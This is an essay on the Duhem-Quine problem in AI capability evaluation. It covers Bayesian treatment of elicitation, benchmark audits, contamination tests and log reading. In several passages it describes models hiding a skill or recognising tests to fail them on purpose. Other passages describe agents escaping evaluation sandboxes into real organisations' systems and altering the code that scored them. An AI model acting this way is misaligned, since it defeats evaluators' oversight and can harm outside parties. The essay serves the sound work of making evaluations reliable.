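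(T ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O

not O

therefore not (T ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ)

All that follows is that at least one statement in the group is false.

Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was not following the orbit they had calculated for it. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They worked out where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun was also advancing too fast, by about 41 seconds of arc per century, or less than an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain this, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity, which accounts for the discrepancy. The two anomalies had looked much alike,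 but only Mercury's was due to an error in Newton's theory, while the one in Uranus's orbit came from the auxiliary assumption about the number of planets.

The forty-task test has the same structure. If the model has the skill, the testers elicit it adequately and the scorer works, the model should complete at least one task. It completes none, so at least one of those three statements is false. The developer concludes that the model lacks the skill.

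Quine extended Duhem's point to every belief, which leaves even more beliefs that could be revised. Suppose someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, goes there and sees none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* lists some ways Quine thought this person could keep the belief. They could decide that they are on a different street, that brick looks different from what they had thought, or that they are hallucinating.

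### What someone can save and what they can reasonably save

Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that Quine's claim that people may keep any belief "come what may" is ambiguous. It could mean that people are capable of clinging to a belief against all the evidence, which is true but uninteresting, or that doing so is always reasonable, which Quine has not shown. To show it, he would have had to examine the rules by which people choose between theories and establish that they never favour one theory over another. He considered only the rule that people should reject a theory once it makes a false prediction.

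Laudan also distinguishes two ways to reconcile a theory with conflicting evidence. One is to make them logically compatible, which is easy because anyone can drop the auxiliary assumption that led to the false prediction. The other is to find new auxiliary assumptions that, together with the theory, imply the evidence. Adams and Le Verrier did this for Uranus, but Le Verrier's attempt for Mercury required a planet that does not exist.

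Duhem agreed that some logically possible choices are unreasonable, and thought that scientists recognise them by "good sense". His example was the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the theory that light consists of particles. That theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault found the opposite, Biot gave up the theory, although he could have blamed an auxiliary assumption instead. But good sense is not very reliable. Duhem had argued that scientists might one day have to replace Newton's mechanics, but as Gillies recounts, he violently rejected Einstein's replacement.

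Quine would reply to Laudan that the rules of good reasoning are themselves beliefs, so people can revise those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious difficulty for Laudan. It matters less to evaluators, because two people who disagree about whether a model has a skill usually accept the same rules of reasoning. They need evidence about the assumption they differ on.

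### Testing the auxiliaries separately

Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish a logical form of the problem, shown in the schema above, from an epistemic form, in which people also have information that makes one assumption more suspect than another. Scientists usually face the epistemic form and regularly solve it. They can get such information by testing the auxiliaries. In Karl Popper's view of science, hypotheses earn acceptance by surviving attempts to refute them. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that Duhem's thesis does not refute this view, because auxiliaries can be tested and earn acceptance in the same way.

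In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, Sober (2004) gives a medical example in which two companies, one in Madison and one in Middleton, each make a tuberculosis test. Each company tries its test on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to have it. The Madison test is positive for 997 of the people with the disease and 2 of those without it. The Middleton test is positive for 990 of the people with the disease and 5 of those without it.

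Suppose a new patient tests positive, and the doctor doesn't know which company's test it was. With Madison's test, this result is about 500 times as probable if the patient has tuberculosis as if not, and with Middleton's it is 198 times as probable. Either way, the result is strong evidence of tuberculosis. But it is hardly evidence at all about which test the doctor used, because if the patient has the disease, the two tests would give this result with almost the same probability. Sober concludes that one observation can bear very differently on a hypothesis and on an auxiliary, even though the doctor needs both to calculate how probable the observation was.

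The example also illustrates Dethier's (2018) claim, in *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence*, that Duhem confused the assumptions needed to derive a prediction with those needed for the prediction to count as evidence. The doctor cannot say exactly how probable a positive result was without knowing which test was used, but can still treat the result as evidence of tuberculosis.

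Calibration of this kind requires cases with known answers. The companies had 2,000, and they had to assume that new patients would respond as the people in those cases did. An evaluator testing a new model for a skill that no earlier model had may have no such cases.

### Dorling's calculation

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and update them on evidence by Bayes's theorem, can calculate how far a failed prediction should lower belief in each member of the group. Jon Dorling worked out the best-known case in 1979. Over the centuries the moon appears to speed up slightly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this from Newton's theory, but Adams later found a mistake in his calculation, and the corrected result did not fit the observations. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences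 were too weak to matter.

Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. After the failed prediction, the theory's probability was still 0.897, while the auxiliary's had dropped to 0.003. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) shows that this result depends more on how well the theory's rivals explain the observation than on the auxiliary's lower prior. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the auxiliary still falls to 0.067. Hardly any of Newton's rivals could account for the moon's motion without giving up the same auxiliary. Dorling put the share that could at about 2%, weighted by how plausible scientists found them, so giving up Newton would have gained astronomers very little. Dorling thinks Marx was in a worse position when workers' living standards rose instead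 of falling, because his rivals could easily explain the rise.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that Dorling has only redescribed a judgement that astronomers had already made. Swapping the theory and the auxiliary throughout the calculation would lead to the conclusion that Newton's theory was at fault. (Swapping only the two priors is not enough, as Dorling's second set of figures shows, because the other probabilities have to be swapped too.) Mayo asks what justifies using one set of numbers rather than the other.

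According to Mayo, a failed prediction counts against a theory only if the auxiliary assumptions have passed severe tests, meaning tests they would probably have failed if they were false. Otherwise, the right conclusion may be that nobody yet knows what went wrong. She argues that the moon's motion by itself left astronomers in about that position and did not show that the auxiliary assumption was almost certainly false.

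Mayo is right that anyone who uses the numbers has to justify them. But the calculation is useful even without precise numbers, because it shows how much the conclusion would change if an assumption were more or less probable.

### The forty failures in numbers

Let H be "the model lacks the skill" and A be "elicitation was adequate". Suppose the developer gives H a prior probability of 0.5 and A a prior of 0.7, and treats them as independent. A model that lacks the skill is certain to fail all forty tasks. A model that has the skill has a 0.05 chance of failing them all if elicitation was adequate, and a 0.9 chance if it was inadequate. Both the case and these figures are invented.

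| Possibility | Probability before the test | Probability of forty failures | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the skill, elicitation adequate | 0.35 | 1 | 0.536 |
| Lacks the skill, elicitation inadequate | 0.15 | 1 | 0.230 |
| Has the skill, elicitation adequate | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.027 |
| Has the skill, elicitation inadequate | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.207 |

To get the last column, multiply the two before it and divide by 0.6525, the total probability of forty failures. Adding the first two rows gives the new probability of H:

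P(H | forty failures) = 0.5 / 0.6525 ≈ 0.77

Adding the first and third rows gives a new probability for A of about 0.56. After the test, the developer is more confident that the model lacks the skill and less confident that elicitation was adequate. Confidence in A falls because forty failures are less probable if elicitation was adequate (0.525) than if it was not (0.95). A model that has the skill is more likely to show it when elicitation is adequate.

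If A has a prior of 0.95 instead, the same forty failures raise the probability of H to about 0.92. The difference between 0.77 and 0.92 comes entirely from what the developer believed about elicitation before the test. A developer who reports 92% confidence in H therefore needs grounds for believing A other than the failures, which lower the probability of A unless the developer was already certain about it.

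Extra tasks don't help much. Even if the developer adds so many that a skilled, well-elicited model would be certain to complete at least one, poor elicitation might still hide the skill with probability 0.9. In that case, with the original prior of 0.7 for A, the probability of H rises only to 0.79 when the model fails every task. Boge makes a related point about scientific theories in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*. A theory is never more probable than any of its parts, so if the evidence leaves one part unsupported, that part's prior caps the probability of the whole theory. Similarly, no number of failures can make "the model lacks the skill and we elicited it adequately" more than 70% probable.

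A calibration study could do more. Suppose researchers train a second model to have the skill and hide it, and the developer's elicitation method brings the skill out. If this result has a probability of 0.9 when the method is adequate for the model under test and 0.1 when it is not, the odds on A rise ninefold, from 7:3 to 21:1, which is a probability of about 0.95. The forty failures then do support H, at about 0.92. But the developer must now also assume that the two models hide skills in similar enough ways for success with one to be evidence about the other.

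The calculation also treats H and A as independent, which may be wrong. A model that can break into networks might also be better at noticing a test and holding back. Suppose the probability that elicitation was adequate is 0.7 if the model lacks the skill but only 0.5 if it has it. The forty failures then raise H to 0.68 rather than 0.77. Roush (2005), in *Testability and Candor*, says that a theory lacks candour in a test if its truth would affect how reliable the test is. Her main examples are theories whose own claims, according to Popper, protect them from refutation, such as psychoanalysis, which can attribute a patient's disagreement to repression. Roush thinks such theories deserve suspicion by default, but that independent evidence for the auxiliary assumptions they affect can remove the problem. The hypothesis that a model is hiding a skill lacks candour in this sense, which is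 a reason to seek independent evidence about elicitation rather than to dismiss the hypothesis.

### What makes an assumption testable

The calculation gives a more exact form of the earlier criterion for testing an assumption. An assumption A is testable if there are some possible data D that would be more probable if A were true than if it were false, given background beliefs B that do not include A:

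P(D | A, B) > P(D | not A, B)

By this definition, even the forty tasks can test whether elicitation was adequate. On the original figures, the probability of at least one success was 0.475 if elicitation was adequate and 0.05 if it was not, so a success would have been good evidence for A, but it would also have shown that the model has the skill. No outcome of this test can support both H and A, so a developer who wants to support both needs a second study.

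B must not include A, or the test would be circular. People also need reasons for believing B that do not depend on A. Otherwise, they could make any assumption testable by adding to B a rule such as "if A is true, this coin will land heads". Lutz (2010), in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability*, argues that a criterion of Sober's counts almost any theory as testable because it restricts auxiliary assumptions too weakly.

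The definition refers to possible data, which may differ from the data somebody has. Statisticians know this problem well from surveys and trials with missing results. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the harness crashes on 20 of them. The model solves 60 of the other 80, or 75%. To report 75% as its success rate on the benchmark, the evaluator must assume that it would also have solved 75% of the tasks that crashed. Statisticians often make a more careful version of this assumption, which Donald Rubin named "missing at random" in 1976. They assume that, after accounting for everything that was recorded, whether a result is missing does not depend on what the result would have been.

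The evaluator cannot tell from the 80 recorded results whether this is true. The model might have solved none of the 20 crashed tasks, if longer tasks crash more often and are also harder, or all of them, if the harness crashed when the model was working fastest. The record would be identical in both cases. If the evaluator has noted each task's length, they can compare crashed tasks with finished ones of the same length, but they must then assume that these are alike in other respects. In 2008 Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proved more generally that for any statistical model in which the missing values affect which results are missing, there is another that fits the recorded data exactly as well and in which the missing values have no such effect.

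The economist Charles Manski's response, developed from the late 1980s, was to ask what the data imply without the assumption. If the model would have failed all 20 crashed tasks, its success rate is 60%. If it would have solved them all, it is 80%. In general, if r is the share of tasks with a recorded result and s is the success rate among those, then

rs ≤ success rate ≤ rs + (1 − r)

The gap between the bounds is 1 − r, the share of missing results, so a larger benchmark wouldn't narrow it. With 10,000 tasks and the same crash rate, the gap would still be 20 percentage points.

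An evaluator can narrow the bounds by assuming more. If the crashed tasks were on average no easier for the model than the others, the upper bound falls to 75%. Manski argues that each extra assumption makes the answer more precise but gives fewer people reason to believe it, so researchers should show what each one contributes. The evaluator can instead collect the missing data. If the evaluator reruns ten of the crashed tasks and the model solves two, the bounds become 62% and 72%, assuming only that the reruns are equivalent to the original attempts. The assumption about the crashed tasks was therefore testable, even though the first record didn't contain their results.

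Manski's method also shows how much a claim about ability depends on the assumption about effort. Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 tasks and nobody knows whether it was trying. Barring flukes and scoring errors, it can do the 30 tasks it solved, but it may or may not be able to do the other 10. The share of tasks within its ability is therefore between 75% and 100%. For the model that failed all 40, the bounds are 0% and 100%, so without an assumption about effort the result places no limit on its ability.

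### Refuting without confirming

The developer in the example assumed that its own elicitation was adequate. A stronger claim is that no method would elicit the skill. One successful method would refute this claim, but no number of failed methods could establish it, because an untried method might still work. Scientific laws have the same asymmetry, on which Popper built his philosophy of science. For example, Kepler's first law states that planets move in ellipses. Enough positions off the ellipse would refute it, as Gillies notes, but no number of positions on the ellipse could establish that every planet will always follow one.

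Failed attempts to elicit a skill do provide some Bayesian support for the claim that no method would elicit it, but how much depends on what we assume about untried methods. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and that if some method would work, each new attempt has a 10% chance of finding one. The probability rises to 0.89 after 20 failures and above 0.99 after 50. This calculation assumes that the methods people try are a fair sample of all possible methods. Suppose instead that, if some method would work, there is a 10% chance that only methods not yet invented would. Then no number of failures with existing methods could raise the probability above 0.91. That 10% is itself a guess about methods nobody can list, and we cannot tell from failures with familiar methods whether it is too high or too low.

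Duhem's problem affects refutation too. A success refutes "no method would elicit the skill" only if the scorer was right, the answer had not leaked into the model's training data, and the elicitation did not teach the model something new. People can usually check these conditions in a particular case, for example by asking the model to repeat the success on a new task. Nobody could confirm the claim that no method would work, because that would require trying every possible method.

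The developer can make the claim easier to test by narrowing it. Anyone with the records can check the claim that "none of these five methods elicited the skill in 100 attempts each." But this is less useful to someone deciding whether to release the model, who wants to know what other people could get it to do. The broader claim could reassure them, but no amount of testing can establish it.

### Reading one result in different ways

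Some people in AI safety argue that black-box evaluations, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, are unlikely to settle major disagreements about risk. They support the argument with two deliberately unrealistic models. One is a look-up table that holds an answer to every test question and nothing else. It would pass a test of knowledge about biological weapons, for example, but would be useless for answering other questions. The second model detects every test question and sends it to a harmless component, which answers as a model without the knowledge would. This model fails the test but can help someone build a weapon when asked other questions. In both cases, the evaluator sees the same outputs as if the test were accurate. To generalise from those outputs, the evaluator needs a theory of how the model works, so people with different theories will draw different conclusions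 from the same result.

The replies to Duhem and Quine weaken the argument in the case of the look-up table. The table shows that the test result doesn't logically imply anything about new questions. Laudan would accept that, since infinitely many incompatible theories imply any finite body of evidence, but he would deny that those theories are equally reasonable. Testers can also check for a table directly. Suppose the skill is multiplying two six-digit numbers. There are 810 billion such problems, counting order. If testers draw 100 at random after the developer has fixed the model, a table that holds 1% of the answers has a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right. The testers still have to assume that users will ask the same kind of questions, but they no longer need a theory to rule out the table.

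The argument is stronger for the model that recognises tests, because fresh questions don't help if the model recognises those as a test too. But this depends on the model being able to tell test questions from real ones, which is itself a factual claim. If testers drew their questions at random from those that users had asked, nothing in the questions could show that they were part of a test. This is hard to do for dangerous skills, since most users never ask for anything that would reveal them. Evidence from a model's internal workings might also help, but researchers need assumptions to interpret it, as they do with evidence from further training.

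Two people can agree about a model before a test and disagree after it without either making a mistake in reasoning. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both start with a probability of 0.5 that the model lacks the skill, but the optimist gives adequate elicitation a probability of 0.95 and the pessimist gives it 0.3. After the forty failures, the optimist's probability that the model lacks the skill rises to 0.92, and the pessimist's rises to 0.61.

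People with different theories can come to agree, provided that they agree on how probable the calibration results would be with and without adequate elicitation. If the optimist and the pessimist both accept the calibration study described earlier, with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the optimist moves to 0.95 and the pessimist to 0.82. After a second, independent study with the same outcome, they are at 0.95 and 0.93. But a pessimist who thinks that the new model hides its skills quite differently from the calibration models will give the results the same probability whether or not elicitation was adequate, and stay at 0.61. The argument about black-box evaluations holds for this pessimist, who would have to look with the optimist for evidence about how similar the models are. The argument does not show that no such evidence exists. To conclude that evaluations cannot settle disagreements,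 one would have to show this for every assumption in dispute.

### Four statuses

An evaluator can list the assumptions behind a claim and sort them by what it would take to test each one. The examples here come from the forty-task test.

| Status | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly checkable | Someone can settle it by inspection or a simple trial, relying only on things that nobody in the dispute questions | The scorer registers a success when someone submits a correct solution |
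| Testable only together with other assumptions | Some possible data would favour it, but only for people who accept certain further assumptions, which they can test separately | Elicitation was adequate |
| Refutable but not confirmable | One observation could overturn it, but no finite number could establish it | No method would elicit the skill |
| Adopted | People choose it, as a convention or as a commitment | A task counts as completed only if the model finishes within an hour |

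The first two differ in degree. Even the test of the scorer assumes that the submitted solution is correct. If someone had good reason to doubt this, the scorer's reliability could be tested only together with that assumption.

The time limit is a convention, since it defines what counts as completing a task. A commitment is a decision to act as if something were true. For example, a developer might decide to treat every new model as having the dangerous skill until outside testers have also failed to elicit it. The developer is not claiming that every new model has the skill, so a model without it would not prove the developer wrong. People can still criticise the decision, for instance because it delays harmless models or because the outside testers use the same methods as the developer.

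## Assuming the test is sound and its questions a fair sample

The assumptions about the test itself can be wrong even though they seem easy to check. Someone can read the answer key, try the scorer on a correct solution, search the training data for the questions, and check what the test machine can connect to. Still, audits in 2026 found serious faults in three benchmarks that people were using to track the best models, two of which experts had vetted before release.

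### Answer keys and scorers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns the history of 12 open-source Python projects into programming tasks. Each task starts from a reported bug or feature request that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. The scorer then runs tests that the model cannot see, some to check that the issue is resolved and others to check that everything else still works. A fix counts only if it passes every test. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 that seemed sound. This selection, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of AI progress in programming.

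By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they raised. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. For example, one task describes only one of three bugs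 that a programmer had fixed together, but its tests cover all three.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% may be much closer to the ceiling than it looks. But the audit covers only one kind of error. OpenAI chose tasks that a model tended to fail, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct fixes. Tests that accept wrong fixes would mostly be among the other 362 tasks, which the engineers did not review.

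OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of these tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers looked at each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

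These counts also cast doubt on the top score. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound. A model that passed 80.3% of the benchmark passed about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of those were broken. On the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of these passes are easy to explain, because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The first review found about 30 tasks with such tests, and the engineers found about 69. Even if the model passed all of them, that leaves at least 26 passes on the first count, or 36 on the engineers', on tasks where a capable programmer would be expected to fail. The model may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered them.

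Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither shows how many broken tasks the filter missed. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 would have given an estimate.

FrontierMath has a different weak point, its answer key. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its hundreds of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. A program compares the model's final answer with the key instead of running hidden tests, so correct grading depends on the key. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It expected most of the flags to be right. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

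An evaluation can avoid depending on an answer key by asking for a proof that a computer can check. Epoch AI does this for another set of 68 problems, using Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. The evaluation then assumes that each problem was translated into Lean correctly, because a model given a wrong translation can prove the wrong thing and still pass. Fifty of the translations come from an existing Google project, and AI produced the other 18. Epoch AI reviewed those 18 but warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

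### Whether the model has seen the questions

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions may be recalling answers when it appears to be working them out. Researchers call this problem contamination. Contamination is a serious possibility for SWE-bench because the original fixes are public and developers train models on public code.

OpenAI first suspected that models had seen the test's tasks in training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that such a parameter had perhaps arrived in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, which it could have learned from the release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, for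 up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the official solution, and a judge model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number, and its answer included the lines that had changed.

A model that had never seen the fix could hardly do that, so the result shows that the model had seen the fixes for those tasks. The opposite result would have been much weaker evidence, because a model can benefit from material it cannot recite. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so nobody can use them to correct a score.

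Outsiders often cannot search a company's training data for test questions, and a model may not recite any that it was trained on. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test for contamination that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to text. It uses the order of the questions in a published file. If that order is arbitrary, there is no reason for a model that has never seen the file to assign it a higher probability than any other order, but a model trained on the file may do so because it has learned the sequence.

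The simplest version shuffles the questions m times and counts the shuffles, b, to which the model assigns a higher probability than it does to the published order. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme without contamination, is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 0.01, because for an uncontaminated model the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. Oren and colleagues' main version of the test splits the file into pieces, compares the published order with the average shuffle within each piece, and tests whether the published order is more probable overall. This version can detect a small but consistent preference for the published order, and it needs far fewer shuffles to reach a very low p-value.

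To measure the contamination test's sensitivity, researchers trained a small model on ordinary text with ten sets of benchmark questions inserted. The test detected all seven sets that appeared between 10 and 100 times, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further trial, detection became reliable at around four copies. The test found little sign of contamination in public models such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral.

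The test assumes that the order of the questions is arbitrary. If a benchmark's creators sorted the questions by topic or numbered them, even a model that never saw the benchmark might assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues suspected this of at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, a well-known collection of exam questions. They checked the test on BioMedLM, which should pass because it was trained only on biomedical papers. They note that nobody can prove an order is arbitrary without knowing how the file was made. But a benchmark's creators can make the order arbitrary by shuffling the questions before they publish.

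A positive result is good evidence of contamination if the order of the questions is arbitrary. A negative result is little evidence against a single copy of the benchmark in the training data. In the experiment, the test came out negative for all three benchmarks that appeared only once, as it usually does for a clean model. A negative result is also little evidence against training on the same questions in a different order or wording.

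Developers now train models with reinforcement learning, which makes contamination harder to detect. The model attempts questions, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Because the model is not learning to predict the text of the question, much of the trace that detectors look for is missing. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) compares detectors on simulated cases of such contamination and finds that existing ones do little better than guessing. The method it proposes does considerably better, though only in cases where the researchers had arranged the contamination themselves.

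Training data can also contain reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from a test question but learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, searching 1% of the text from the first stage of training and all of the later material, about 260 gigabytes. A program picked out the passages most similar to each test question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Developers use filters to keep test questions out of training data, but the best single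 filter caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and none caught even 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

The search also showed that at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data word for word. The Olmo team was reporting results on ZebraLogic and had filtered its data, but these questions remained. It has since corrected the error.

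To measure the effect of rewordings, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed artificial duplicates into training data at the rate they had estimated for natural ones, 4 items in 10,000. Scores on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on questions with no duplicate in the training data. The experiment shows that such contamination can raise MuSR scores, but it doesn't show that any existing scores are inflated, because the researchers had found nothing resembling MuSR in the Olmo data they searched.

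Not all of this is clearly contamination. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which many programming tutorials also explain. A person who had practised this would not be cheating on a test of basic Python, but the same practice would matter a great deal if someone took the score as a sign that the model can solve unfamiliar problems. Whether a model has seen verbatim copies of the questions is a matter of fact, but how similar a rewording must be to count as contamination depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

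### Whether the environment was closed

Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Testers have to assume that the agent can reach only what they meant it to reach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in security evaluations had escaped the environments meant to contain them and entered the systems of real organisations. Some of the evaluations that Anthropic described at the end of July dated back to April, so people who read those results in the meantime were relying on an assumption that was already false.

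A breach of this kind can harm people outside the test. It also changes what the score means, because an agent with access to the outside world may be doing an easier or different task than the one the testers set.

Testers can disprove the claim that there is no way out of an environment but can't confirm it, and the same is true of the claim that no method would elicit a skill. They can check the narrower claim that nothing left the environment during a particular run, but they need a complete record of the run and someone to read it.

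Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should routinely read the logs of what agents did. Most agent benchmarks report only whether the agent passed or failed, not how. They read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from METR, Apollo Research, the AI Security Institute and others. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to security exercises in blog posts, visited the page that hosts the benchmark's data, or looked up a later fix in a project's history. A few agents had altered the code that scored them. Other scores were too low. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, overly strict marking understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

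In their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. One of its measures is how often an agent succeeds in all five attempts. They conclude that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made this measure understate the leading agents' capability by nearly half.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that fixing benchmarks cannot replace reading logs, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut and more capable agents will probably find more inventive ones. The audits of SWE-bench support this, since they found a great many faults that careful review in advance had missed. But Kirgis and colleagues found their examples by looking for problems, so the examples show what can go wrong, not how often it does. Reading logs can also miss contamination. An agent may type in a fix it remembers just as it would one it had worked out, and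 the log will look the same unless the agent's reasoning mentions the memory.

How thoroughly someone must read the record of a test depends on what they want to show. One confirmed case is enough to show that agents sometimes delete a customer's database. But to claim that an agent never did so during a test, the reader must be confident that they missed no deletion in what may be thousands of steps.

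### What the questions are a sample of

If the scorer works, the questions are new to the model, and the environment is closed, then the score is a correct record of how the model did on the tested questions. To say anything about other questions, an evaluator has to treat the tested questions as a sample.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the two quantities involved as follows. For a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the observed error is

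R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The expected error is the average over the whole population from which the items came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Inferring a model's expected error from its observed error on a test requires three conditions: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. All three can be relaxed, though with drawbacks. Researchers slightly violate the first condition whenever they use test scores to choose between designs, because the models then depend partly on the test. The observed error may still be a fair guide, but the margin around it widens, so the evaluator needs more items. A random sample from a fixed population can replace the independent draws in the second condition. The number of items needed depends on how precise the answer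 has to be.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the second condition "not directly testable" and treat it as a guide to collecting data. The data can't show whether it holds, as an example illustrates. One author picks a single textbook at random and draws 40 exercises from it, while another picks a new textbook for each exercise. A model solves 20 out of 40 in both cases. The first author's exercises are independent draws within the one textbook, so no statistical test on those 40 results could reveal that they have a common source. But the first score is an estimate for that book, while the second is an estimate for textbooks in general. Readers can only tell which estimate they have if they know how the author chose the exercises. Many benchmark authors wrote their questions or took what was available instead of sampling them, which makes it hard to say what population the score describes.

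The condition has testable consequences. If the items are independent draws from one distribution, the model should do about as well on the first half of the file as on the second. Results on two questions from the same writer or source should agree no more often than results on any other two. A second sample collected in the same way should give the same score, apart from chance variation. Failing any of these checks counts against the condition, but passing them all doesn't show that the questions fairly represent a subject, since a benchmark drawn from a single textbook could also pass.

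The best-known check of the last kind is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and ran existing models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain drops of this size. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy on 10,000 images will differ from that by less than one percentage point in 95 samples out of 100.

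At least one of the conditions was therefore false, but the drop alone did not show which, which is the problem Duhem described. The models might have depended on the old test images, since researchers had spent years keeping whatever did well on them. Or the new images might have come from a slightly different distribution. Comparing older and newer models helps distinguish these explanations. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old images, the drop should have been larger for newer, better models, or at least no smaller. Instead the drop shrank, because each percentage point of improvement on the old test set went with more than one on the new. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and Freiesleben and Zezulka accept this reading.

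The order of the models hardly changed, so the old scores showed which models were better, even though they were a poor guide to how often each would be right. Later image collections show the same pattern. This is reassuring for ranking image classifiers, but a developer who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous needs the absolute level. The result also suggests that the "one distribution" assumption is hard to meet, because a team that tried to copy a benchmark's procedure, using the original instructions, still produced measurably different questions.

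### Forty failures as a sample

In the forty-task example, the model completed nothing. Let p be its true success rate on the population the tasks came from. If the tasks are independent draws, the chance of failing all forty is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest success rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

If a model fails all forty tasks, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 7%, because a higher rate would make forty failures less than 5% likely. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation of this bound.

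A 7% success rate is not very low for a dangerous skill. A model that succeeds at 5% of such tasks has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent tasks. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer would need 299 tasks without a success.

Now suppose the developer made the 40 tasks from eight templates, five to a template, changing only names and details. In the worst case, a model that fails one task from a template always fails the other four. The developer then has eight independent results rather than 40, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%.

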